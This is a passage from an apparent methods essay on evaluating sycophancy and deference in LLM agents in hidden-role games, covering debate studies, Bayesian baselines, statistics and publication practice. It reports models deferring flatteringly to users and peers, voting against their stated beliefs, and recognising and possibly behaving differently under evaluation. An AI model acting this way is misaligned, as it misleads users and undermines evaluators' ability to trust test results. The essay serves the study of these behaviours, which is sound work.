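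Even a real switch may be reasonable. If a model is unsure about a diagnosis, a physician's opinion should influence its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, try to separate reasonable switches from sycophancy by measuring uncertainty first. They ask each question 50 or 100 times and calculate the entropy H of the answers, the same measure of uncertainty that *CSP4SDG* uses for roles. H is zero if every answer is the same. The model then chooses among four options, receives a fifth that is always wrong, and decides whether to switch.

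Averaged over seven models, the switch rate was 10% to 29% when entropy (H) was zero, depending on the subject, and 30% to 40% when it was higher. GPT-5.4 switched in 6% to 17% of cases when certain and in 16% to 30% when uncertain. Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute the rest to uncertainty.

A model that switches to a newly suggested option is not necessarily deferring. It can pick option A every time because the other options are worse, then prefer a new option on its merits. Guo and colleagues found more switching when the new option was the wrong answer that the model had chosen most often from the full list of ten, so some switches may be a return to the model's own favourite. A control that shows all five options from the start, without suggesting any of them, would measure how often the model picks the fifth option unprompted.

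*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* similarly found that models adopted a source's errors more often when the errors matched answers they already considered plausible. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on which false accusation the game uses. In A's round, B has an alibi and E does not, so rejecting a baseless accusation against B is much easier than rejecting the same accusation against E.

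### The same opinion from a different speaker

Deference may show up as a difference between two speakers who deserve equal trust. Besides comparing a user's opinion with a third party's, Atwell and colleagues ask the model for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. If X is the outcome and V is some evidence about it, the model's answers imply that its probability after seeing V should be

P*(X | V) = P(V | X) P(X) / [P(V | X) P(X) + P(V | not X) (1 − P(X))].

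The study covers predictions about how conversations will end, moral judgements, and judgements about what different cultures find acceptable. It measures sycophancy by the change in log odds when "I believe" replaces a named stranger's belief, and by the change in the typical gap between the model's stated probability and P*.

A witness who doubles the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.69, on the log-odds scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini gave the user only about 0.07 more weight than the stranger. Llama 3.2 gave the user 1.16 more in its 1-billion-parameter version and 0.62 more in its 3-billion-parameter version, so the word "I" moved the larger model's answer nearly as much as one honest witness would.

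A user's opinion may sometimes deserve more weight than a stranger's, for example when the question is about the user's own culture. Experimenters can rule this out by telling the model that the user and the stranger have the same information. The gap from P* has a more basic problem. P* leaves the opinion out of the evidence, so a model that gives a well-informed opinion the weight it deserves would still move away from P*, and the measure would count that movement as error.

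Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increases this error when a model has already overreacted to the evidence and often reduces it when the model has underreacted. Most of that follows from arithmetic, because if an agreeing user pushes a probability up, it moves further from the target when it was already too high and closer when it was too low, unless it overshoots. The researchers correctly describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

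Their training experiment shows how a comparison between speakers can mislead. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on its answers that came closest to Bayes' rule, and the extra pull of a user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the stranger's own pull rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total shift towards the user fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers asked each question five times, the total rose after training, from 0.51 to 0.77. The model had mostly learned to treat the two speakers alike rather than to resist unsupported opinions.

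#### Agreement at somebody else's expense

When a model agrees with a user, usually nobody loses anything. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) changes this by presenting 100 factual questions as bets between the user and a friend, so that siding with the user makes the friend lose. The user is right in half of the prompts and the order of the two answers varies, so an unbiased model should name the user as the winner half the time, even if it makes mistakes. The paper measures bias as the distance from 50%.

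| How often the model picked the user | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User was right | 82.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| User was wrong | 3.4% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Average | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Ben Natan and Tsur speculate that Claude and Mistral overcompensate when agreement would harm someone, which they call "moral remorse". Claude may instead have assumed that the person asking was likely to hold the misconception in question, since the questions came from a collection about common misconceptions. The measure doesn't show why a model favours one side.

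The order of the answers had a similar effect. When the user was wrong, Gemini sided with the user 12.5% of the time if the user's answer came first and 23.9% if it came last. Balancing the order cancels this effect on average, but a test that always put the user last would have counted some of it as sycophancy. The published significance levels also overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers sent each prompt 50 times with randomness turned off, so their 20,000 prompts per model amount to little more than 400 different ones. GPT-4o's three-point tilt corresponds to about 12 of those.

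In hidden-role games, clearing one player makes the others more suspect. Suppose Bob and Dave accuse each other with equally good evidence, and one of them has just praised the agent's reasoning. If the agent's vote changes when the evaluator swaps who gave the praise, the praise affected its judgement.

#### Reliability, status and authorship

Some differences between speakers should affect how readily a model agrees with them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) told three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters that a peer's message came from a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. Replacing a poor record with a strong one multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the model's own by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Replacing the member of the public with a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0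 and 2.2.

It is sensible to give more weight to reliability than to titles. But "a strong track record" doesn't specify how reliable Dave is, so nobody can say whether 1.8 was too low or 6.7 too high. An evaluator can fix this by stating that Dave was right in eight of ten earlier choices between two suspects. If he is equally reliable whichever suspect is guilty, his next choice between two suspects should multiply the odds that the one he names is guilty by four.

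### Judging deference from written reasons

Yao and colleagues look for deference in what agents write. Their sycophancy score for agent a is

SS = (1/R) Σ_r (1/N) Σ_n s(a, n, r),

where R is the number of rounds, N is the number of other agents, and s is a mark from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini gives the mark after reading the dialogue. A high mark means that the agent's new answer merely echoes agent n's previous one, and a low mark means that it shows independent reasoning.

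Across the debate settings on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the score correlated strongly with how often agents abandoned a correct position (r = 0.902). But the two measures are not independent, because the dialogue that GPT-5-mini reads shows when an agent switches to a peer's wrong answer, and that switch may itself lead to a high score.

A player like Carol, who agrees with Alice without explaining why, can be scored as sycophantic even if she weighed Alice's account. Instructing agents to explain their judgments would probably lower their sycophancy scores without changing how they decide.

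Batra and colleagues show that agents can reach a new answer before they write any reasons for it. They forced agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing anything else. Among full responses that changed the agent's previous answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. When agents revised without seeing any peers' messages, it matched only 13% to 35% of the time.

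The model had often effectively settled on its answer before it wrote the explanation in the transcript. That doesn't make changing its answer sycophantic, because a good argument can also persuade a reader immediately. In Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer had about twice the effect of the answer without the reasoning, so the agents were responding to more than how many peers gave each answer. The altered-evidence tests are needed to determine whether they responded to good reasoning in particular.

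### How agreement spreads through a group

After a debate, an outsider may want to know how many separate opinions the group still contains. Batra and colleagues estimate this for three agents with

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and the group is worth one.

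On questions that had initially divided the agents, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of revision without contact. An outsider who counted the debaters as three independent witnesses would therefore make the same mistake as the agent that gave E 57% after one report and two copies.

A low n_eff can result from justified agreement as well as from deference. Three ideal reasoners who shared all their evidence would reach the same conclusion, so their three votes would also count as only one. A more useful test is whether debate improved the shared conclusion. For Qwen and Gemma, majority accuracy after three rounds of debate was only about one percentage point higher than in the initial vote, and Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage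 points more common after debate than after revision alone. In groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the initial majority prevailed 73% to 83% of the time.

#### Compared with people

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 recorded discussions between people. Each human group had tried to solve the Wason task, a logic puzzle that involves choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Shao ran the same DeepSeek model in a chat mode and a reasoning mode.

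In the 45 groups in which every person spoke, people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. The corresponding agent groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it is fairer than the planned one, in which a silent participant's outdated answer could prevent agreement. Counting only the answers people had submitted gave almost the same gaps.

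To see how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. The table covers all 100 groups.

| Agents | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning, messages visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

Contact with other agents roughly doubled correct agreement among chat agents and made wrong agreement about seven times as common. The reasoning agents mostly agreed because each had solved the puzzle alone, so their high agreement was not a sign of deference.

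When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't repeat the hidden-message run on this version. The agents may have misled one another, or each may have made the same mistake separately.

Human groups are a useful comparison but a poor standard, since people can also disagree out of stubbornness or lack of interest. Whether agents converge more or less than people may depend on the task. In a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, agents converged less than people did.

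### Agents that refuse good testimony

*PARROT* and Guo and colleagues' test both give agents only wrong suggestions, so an agent that ignores everyone would score perfectly on resisting pressure. Celebi and colleagues warn against confusing robustness with what they call stubborn error, where a model rejects the expert's answer but keeps its own wrong one. GPT-5 did this 45 times, almost as often as it gave the expert's answer.

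Yao and colleagues' measure of "disagreement collapse" has a related problem. It takes debates in which the agents disagree and at least one is right, and counts how many fail to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. A debate therefore counts as a collapse even if one agent is right, the other is wrong and neither changes its answer. Two Llama agents had a rate of 86% on CommonsenseQA, but some of those failures may come from a wrong agent keeping its answer rather than a correct agent giving in.

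The same researchers wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". In debates between two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was lowest when both were peacemakers, but it varied only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations. The best settings often paired a more agreeable agent with a more combative one. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy peaked at 82.1% with two troublemakers. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, so prompting for dissent didn't make either debate more accurate than Qwen alone. *The Cost of Consensus* also raises the concern that agents told to disagree would attack sound reasoning, but it didn't test this.

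Models may also give too much weight to their own answers without any such prompt. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages, so that a peer's text appeared to be the agent's own earlier answer and vice versa. The agents moved towards whichever answer was labelled as their own. The label multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. An agent with this bias could appear independent in a test where its peers are always wrong.

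A test of deference therefore needs cases in which the peers are right because they know something the agent doesn't. If the agent could have worked out the answer alone, it can pass without using their testimony. Well-supported and baseless accusations should sound equally confident. Some baseless accusations should happen to name the impostor, and some well-supported ones should name an innocent player, because the agent can't see who the impostor is and has to judge each accusation by its support. A reference observer can then supply the right response in each case.

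To score an agent's response to the three witnesses against E, the evaluator divides the agent's actual change in log odds by the change the evidence warrants, which is ln 8 for three independent reports and ln 2 for one report and two copies of it. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a higher ratio indicates deference, and a lower one means the agent gave the testimony too little weight. In the table, each agent starts with a probability of 1/7 for E.

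| Agent | After three independent reports | Ratio | After one report and two copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 57% | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| Counts voices | 57% | 1 | 57% | 3 |
| Treats any group as one witness | 25% | 1/3 | 25% | 1 |
| Ignores its peers | 14% | 0 | 14% | 0 |

If the evaluator used only copied testimony, the agent that treats any group as one witness would score as well as the one that weighs the evidence. If the evaluator used only independent testimony, the agent that counts speakers would score just as well. If the three reports had no support, the right response would be to stay at 14%, so the agent that ignores its peers would get a perfect score.

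## Combining the tests in one study

An agent that correctly weighs the three reports against E may still change its vote when someone rephrases them. If the evaluator runs all the tests on the same saved rounds, the results describe the same decisions and can be read together.

1. Write down the claim, the tests and the results that would refute it.
2. Build or record several hundred rounds and save each one just before the vote.
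3. Set some rounds aside for trying out prompts and rewrites, and leave them out of the results.
4. Run simple programs with known habits through the tests.
5. Give the agent every version of each saved round several times, in a fresh session each time. The versions are the original, a change of tone, a moved sighting, an irrelevant edit, and agreement that is either independent or copied.
6. Ask separate copies of the agent what they believe, and check its speeches against the log.
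7. Use the results to predict how the agent will behave in live games, then play those games against varied opponents.

A claim might read, "When this agent is a crew member, its vote follows the evidence available to it, and a change of tone changes its vote less than five percentage points more often than an exact repeat does." The plan should name the model version, prompt and memory system, because together they make up the agent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends defining what a test measures and what it leaves out before running it. This guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, mainly concerns tests of capability, but the recommendation applies just as well to tests of social judgement.

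The five-point limit matters because failing to find an effect of tone doesn't show that there is none, since a small study can miss a real one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. It also compares a model with itself, where the analysis should find no difference, and includes changes with known effects, which the analysis should detect.

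Step 4 does the same for a game. A program that always votes with the most confident speaker must fail the wording test, and a reference observer must pass it. If the program passes, the rewrites are too mild.

### Frozen rounds and live games

In a frozen round, the agent receives the same text twice except for the change under test, so a consistent difference in its votes must come from that change. Live games can't isolate a change this way. If Alice words her first speech differently, Carol may answer differently and Dave may then accuse someone else, leaving the two games with little in common by the time of the vote.

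But a frozen round can't show whether the agent would have followed the right player or asked Alice a useful question. It may also attribute speeches to the agent that it would never have made. Using rounds saved from the agent's own games avoids the second problem but gives the evaluator less control over the evidence.

If the agent followed tone in the frozen rounds, its votes in the live games should move closer to the reference observer's when the speeches are reworded neutrally. The evaluator should test this by passing every speech through a neutral rewriting model in a random half of the live games. If the votes don't move closer, the effect of tone may have been too small to matter in ordinary play, or the frozen rounds may have exaggerated it.

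### Reading the results together

The table gives the pattern to expect from five kinds of agent.

| Agent | Wording test | Evidence test | Statement test | Belief test | Peer test | Remaining rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows evidence | Few flips beyond those between repeats | Most votes move to the new suspect | Cites sightings that match the log | Beliefs follow the evidence and match votes | Independent reports count for more than copies | It has learned this game's usual clues and would fail under other rules |
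| Follows tone | Many flips, towards the surer speaker | Few votes move | Often repeats the surer speaker's claims | Beliefs jump after a confident speech | Confident speakers persuade it with or without support | The rewrites removed evidence or were harder to follow |
| Follows the majority | Few flips | Few votes move | Repeats accusations without new facts | Beliefs follow the number of accusers | Copies count as much as independent reports | It lost track of who heard what from whom |
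| Knows the answer but votes otherwise | Beliefs hold steady, votes may flip | Beliefs move, votes often don't | Makes accurate claims that don't fit its vote | Names the right suspect, votes for another | Votes join the group while beliefs hold steady | The private question left more room for reasoning than the vote did |
| Guesses | Many flips, but no more than between repeats | No more votes move than between repeats | Makes few supported claims | Beliefs vary between repeats | No consistent shift | The rounds contain too little evidence, or it misread the rules |

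Each rival explanation needs its own follow-up test. Changing the rules would expose an agent that only knows the usual clues. If an agent that follows the majority stops counting repeated claims as separate evidence once it receives a list of who told whom, its problem was keeping track of sources. If an agent votes against its stated belief, the evaluator can allow the same amount of reasoning before the question and before the vote, to check whether a difference in reasoning explains the mismatch.

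Some guessers would not produce the pattern in the last row. For example, an agent that always picks the first name on the list never flips unless the evaluator shuffles the names.

Real agents will often fit two rows. For example, an agent might rely on what it has seen, but follow the group when it has seen nothing. If the evaluator averaged over all its seats, this agent would show moderate results on every test. Splitting the results by what the agent had seen would reveal both habits.

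Results from ordinary games often can't distinguish between the last two rows. In Yuan and colleagues' games, the crew often failed to eject an impostor whose lies the log could disprove. The crew may have missed the lies, or noticed them and voted for someone else anyway. Asking them privately before the vote would help show which happened.

### How many games

Suppose the evaluator saves 300 rounds, each with five surviving crew members, and has a copy of the agent vote from each of those seats. That makes 1,500 votes. But the five copies in a round hear the same speeches, so a speech that misleads one will probably mislead others too. If the correlation between votes in the same game is 0.3, the design effect, which is the factor by which this overlap inflates the variance, is

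1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2.

The 1,500 votes then give as much information as 1,500 / 2.2 ≈ 682 independent votes. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is 3.8 percentage points instead of the 2.5 that 1,500 independent votes would give.

Adding games helps much more than adding votes per game. A total of 3,000 votes would be worth 811 independent votes if ten came from each of the 300 games, but 1,364 if five came from each of 600 games. No number of votes from the original 300 games could be worth more than 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 independent votes.

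The 0.3 is invented. The real figure can vary widely, so an evaluator should estimate it from a pilot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors on three benchmarks with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one benchmark and by about three on another, which had many questions about each passage of text.

The right cluster is sometimes larger than a game. If the evaluator made the 300 rounds by swapping names in 30 scripts, there are only 30 independent situations, and the cluster is the script. The test that moves A's sighting uses only A's seat, so 300 separately written rounds give 300 independent votes.

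#### What repeating a prompt can do

Running each version several times reduces the noise from the agent's random choice of words. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions the test happens to include.

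*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when models were compared on the same questions, random variation in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points when the analysis ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Matching the answers question by question and averaging over repeats reduced it to between two and four points. Repeating existing rounds is therefore worth the money when writing a new round costs more than running one.

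Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most likely next word, because this can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67% at its normal temperature would score 75% at zero. If people will use the agent at its normal temperature, the evaluator should test it at that temperature.

The margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. With enough repeats, an evaluator can know almost exactly how an agent treats 300 saved rounds and still be quite unsure how it would treat a new one. Claims about the agent's social judgement need the second kind of accuracy, which has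 a wider margin of error.

### Comparing versions of the same round

A paired test compares each round with its own altered version, so differences in difficulty between rounds cancel out. For the wording test, the evaluator takes the share of votes in a round that change after rewriting and subtracts the share that change between two identical runs. Suppose these differences average three percentage points across the 300 rounds, with a standard deviation of 35. The standard error is

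35 / √300 ≈ 2.0 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7. It includes zero, so the study hasn't shown that tone matters. It also extends past five, so the study hasn't shown that the effect is below the agreed limit. The honest result is "undecided". Halving the margin would take about 1,200 rounds, or fewer if more repeats reduced the standard deviation.

Because each round contributes one number, this calculation already allows for the correlation between its five votes. For more complicated scores, the evaluator can resample by game. A program draws 300 games at random from the original 300, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Whenever the program draws a game, it must include all of that game's votes, rewrites and repeats.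 *A Calibrated Instrument* similarly resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

#### Many comparisons

An evaluator who runs enough tests will find an effect by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At the usual 5% threshold, at least one of the six comparisons falsely showed a difference 19% of the time. With real data from six models, five of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards.

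The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05. Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The second passes (0.012 against 0.0125) and the third fails (0.030 against 0.0167), so two are significant.

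This correction is unnecessary if the claim requires every test to succeed, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. It is needed when any one success would count as a finding, as when an evaluator tries six rewrites and reports the one that changed the most votes.

### Prompts, memory and opponents

A result may depend on the prompt or the other players as much as on the model. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, with six crew members and two impostors. They varied the software around the models. In 192 games, they gave the impostors either a minimal prompt, with only the rules and their role, or one that added tactics and worked examples, such as how to invent a believable alibi.

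Impostors won 47 of 96 games with the minimal prompt and 40 of 96 with the tactical one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The results also differed between models. The tactical prompt lowered Qwen3.6-27B's win rate by 12.5 points against one type of crew and 20.8 against another, but GPT-4.1-mini's stayed the same or rose slightly. In follow-up games, two other models' win rates were 10 to 11 points higher with the tactical prompt. These differences are noisy too, but they don't support assuming that a prompt will affect different models in the same way.

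Changing the crew's memory and planning had a clearer effect. One set-up used a language model to update a record of beliefs about each player, and planned one step at a time. The other kept a plain log of recent events and followed a longer-term plan. Switching from the first to the second cut impostor wins from 60% to 25% when every player ran on GPT-4.1-mini. With Qwen, impostor wins rose from 44% to 52% after the same switch, which may be noise. Ahn and colleagues changed memory and planning together, so it is unclear which change mattered.

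The effect may also have little to do with judging others. The crews won 105 of the 192 games, but 98 of those wins came from finishing their tasks and only seven from voting out both impostors. A set-up could therefore have looked successful because it helped the crew work faster, even if it didn't help them spot liars.

Opponents made a large difference too. Ahn and colleagues also had 12 models play each other in every combination, under four set-ups. In one set-up, impostors won all 24 games against crews running on Qwen3.5-9B but only six of 24 against crews running on Gemini-3-flash, so testing against the Qwen crews alone would have suggested that impostors always win.

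An evaluator should therefore repeat the frozen tests with at least two prompts and two memory systems to see whether the effects of tone and evidence persist, which win rates don't measure. Each memory system has to process the round from the beginning, because one system's notes may omit something that another would have kept. It also has to reprocess the round when the evaluator moves A's sighting from C to F. If A's saved notes still mention C, the agent receives two contradictory accounts.

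Opponents in the live games should come from several model families and include both weak and strong players. Keeping one opponent out of all earlier trials shows whether the results carry over to a player the prompt wasn't tuned for.

### Detecting that the agent recognises the test

A model in a hidden-role game may detect that a planted accusation is a test and check it more carefully than it would in ordinary play.

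*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Each model read transcripts of both kinds and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it an evaluation. The models' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance is 0.5.

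To adapt this to a game, the evaluator can mix edited rounds with untouched ones and ask a fresh copy of the agent which ones were edited. Both sets of rounds should come from games between the same models. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, so using different models could make the edited rounds seem easier or harder to recognise than they are. The wording of the questions also matters, and questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

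Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may make it suspicious. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for recognition without asking anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on that activity could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied.

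To find out whether recognition of a test changes the agent's votes, which these measurements don't show, the evaluator can tell one copy that the round tests social judgement and another that it is an ordinary match. If the first copy resists baseless accusations much better, the frozen tests may overstate how careful the agent is elsewhere. If the two copies behave alike, recognition is a smaller concern, although an agent may not believe what the evaluator tells it.

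### What to publish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. A report therefore can't just cite a standard procedure. Others need enough material to repeat the study and recalculate its results:

- the original plan, with its limits and any later changes
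- every version of each published round, including what each player had seen, and the lists of facts used to check the rewrites
- the exact model version, provider, prompts, memory system, temperature and reasoning effort
- the code for the game, the scoring and the reference observer, including the observer's assumptions about how often players lie
- full records of the agent's and any model judge's inputs and outputs, including failed runs and the rules for excluding them
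- the number of games and votes behind each result, its margin of error, and the results of all the tests, not only the significant ones
- the checks for test recognition, and any remarks by the agent about being tested.

The most useful file is a table with one row per vote. Each row should list the game, seat, version and repeat, the agent's vote and stated belief, and the probability that the reference observer assigned to each suspect. Readers can then count how many individual votes changed, group them by game and try a different correction, which they can't do with average scores.

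Future models may train on published rounds. The International Network's guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, but then outsiders can't inspect them. With a hidden-role game, the evaluator can instead publish the rounds behind the reported results and the program that generated them, then test the next model on new rounds from the same program.
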